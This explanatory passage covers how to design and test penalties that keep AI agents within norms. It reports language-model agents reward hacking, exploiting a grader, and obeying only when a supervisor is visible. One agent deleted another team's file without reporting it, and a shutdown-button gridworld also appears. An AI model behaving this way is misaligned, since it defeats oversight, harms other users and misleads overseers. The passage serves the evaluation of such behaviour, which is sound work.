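Two agents trained with the same penalty can behave differently because training involves chance. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in some of the Gridworlds. In one world, the agent must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. One run of their 14-billion-parameter model scored almost perfectly there, but the result was not stable across runs.

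Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to make their comparison of algorithms less noisy. The designer of a penalty should keep those runs, because a penalty that fails in one training run out of five is unreliable. The final Pac-Man tests also averaged results over 20 newly trained policies. But an average may not describe any particular agent, so the designer has to test an agent thoroughly before using it.

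Designers should inspect high scores most closely, because a loophole often raises the task reward. If the agent is a language model, they can also read its written reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. The models often presented the exploit as a legitimate solution, so reviewers should check the actions as well as the explanation. They also need another way to find the 28 per cent of cheating episodes that included no explicit rationale.

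A good safety score can be accidental too. In another Gridworld, an agent may be shut down on its way to the goal and can press a button to prevent this. The hidden score rewards agents that do not press it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but Çağatan and Zhao found that it had misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect and walked into it. A model that identified the tile correctly might have behaved differently.

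### Switching the penalty off

Once an agent has stopped learning, switching off the penalty does not change its behaviour unless something the agent observes also changes, such as the presence of a camera, a supervisor or a prompt that mentions a test. Some diesel cars similarly behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The designer should therefore vary these cues and compare violation rates with and without them.

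In the Gridworld with the forbidden tile, the agent loses the 30 points only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the runs. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden score subtracts 30 in either case.

| Language model | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, without training in this world | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the visible reward | About 40 | About 25 |

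The gap is about 15 points for both models, which is half of 30, so both must have crossed the tile in nearly every run without a supervisor. But GPT-5-mini crossed it whether or not the supervisor was present. Its prompt described neither the reward nor the penalty, so it was not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

The trained model scored about 40, so it cannot have always crossed the tile. Always crossing would have lost it an average of 15 points to the supervisor and left it with at most 35, even before it lost points for its steps. It must usually have avoided the tile under supervision and crossed it otherwise. The gap between the scores does not distinguish these two behaviours, but separate violation rates for supervised and unsupervised episodes would.

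Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections to give the agent a constant reason to comply. The agent must not be able to tell which runs the designer will inspect. If the designer inspects only one run in ten, the break-even rule requires a penalty ten times as large. The penalty must stay in force if the agent keeps learning after training, because otherwise the agent may learn that violations have become worthwhile.

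### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent breaks the norm with probability p in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

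p ≈ 3 / n

An agent that commits no violations in 300 test runs may still have a true violation rate of about 1 per cent. If it commits none in 3,000 runs, the rate may still be about 0.1 per cent, which would mean about one violation a day for a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day.

These limits assume that the test detects every violation, and they double if it detects only half. Choosing the best of several agents also weakens the evidence. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over 300 runs, so if a designer tests 20 such agents, at least one will probably pass by luck. The designer should test the chosen agent again on new runs.

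Repeating a scenario may add little information. If an agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, 300 runs over 25 scenarios amount to only 25 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

Agents that communicate are not independent either. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. Even if all 100 agents had clean records just before that discovery, those records would have been poor evidence of how the agents would behave over the next hour.

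The calculation also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. A robot that breaks the norm whenever its usual route is closed will show no violations in any number of test runs with the route open. If the route is closed on one day in five in service, the robot will break the norm on those days.

Vaid's agents likewise cheated far more often once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that in networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds after Vaid planted one violation. A designer could not have predicted either increase from more runs under the old conditions, and so should run some tests under new ones.

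### A current test of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often language-model agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, it ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

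*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

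Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. That interval is too wide to rank it reliably against models a few points away, but narrow enough to separate it from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, as would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first would be dangerous in one kind of job and reliable in the rest, so a buyer should also look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes.

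The test can show that a finished model often cheats on tasks it has probably not seen before. But the models also differ in size, data and training, so the test cannot show whether a norm penalty caused a low cheating rate. To find that out, a developer would have to test two versions of one model, trained with and without the penalty. The developer would also need to measure how often the agent succeeds without cheating, because an agent that simply gives up gets a perfect score.

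A low rate of cheating also does not guarantee that an agent will comply with other norms. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. A company that wants its agent not to phone customers at night still has to test the agent on that specific norm.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

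The table gives the likely causes of four common test results, with a check for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent idles | The penalty is above its upper limit, or the agent stopped exploring before it found a lawful route | Whether a lawful run earns more under the full reward than waiting does |
| Violations are as common as without the penalty | The penalty is too small or too late, or the violation condition misses the behaviour | Whether the training records show a penalty for each violation |
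| The score is clean but people can see harm | The agent has found a loophole | What the agent does in its highest-scoring runs, and whether the written condition covers it |
| The agent obeys in familiar layouts and fails in new ones | It has memorised safe routes, or the detector relies on details of the training layouts | Whether the detector still recognises violations in the new layouts |
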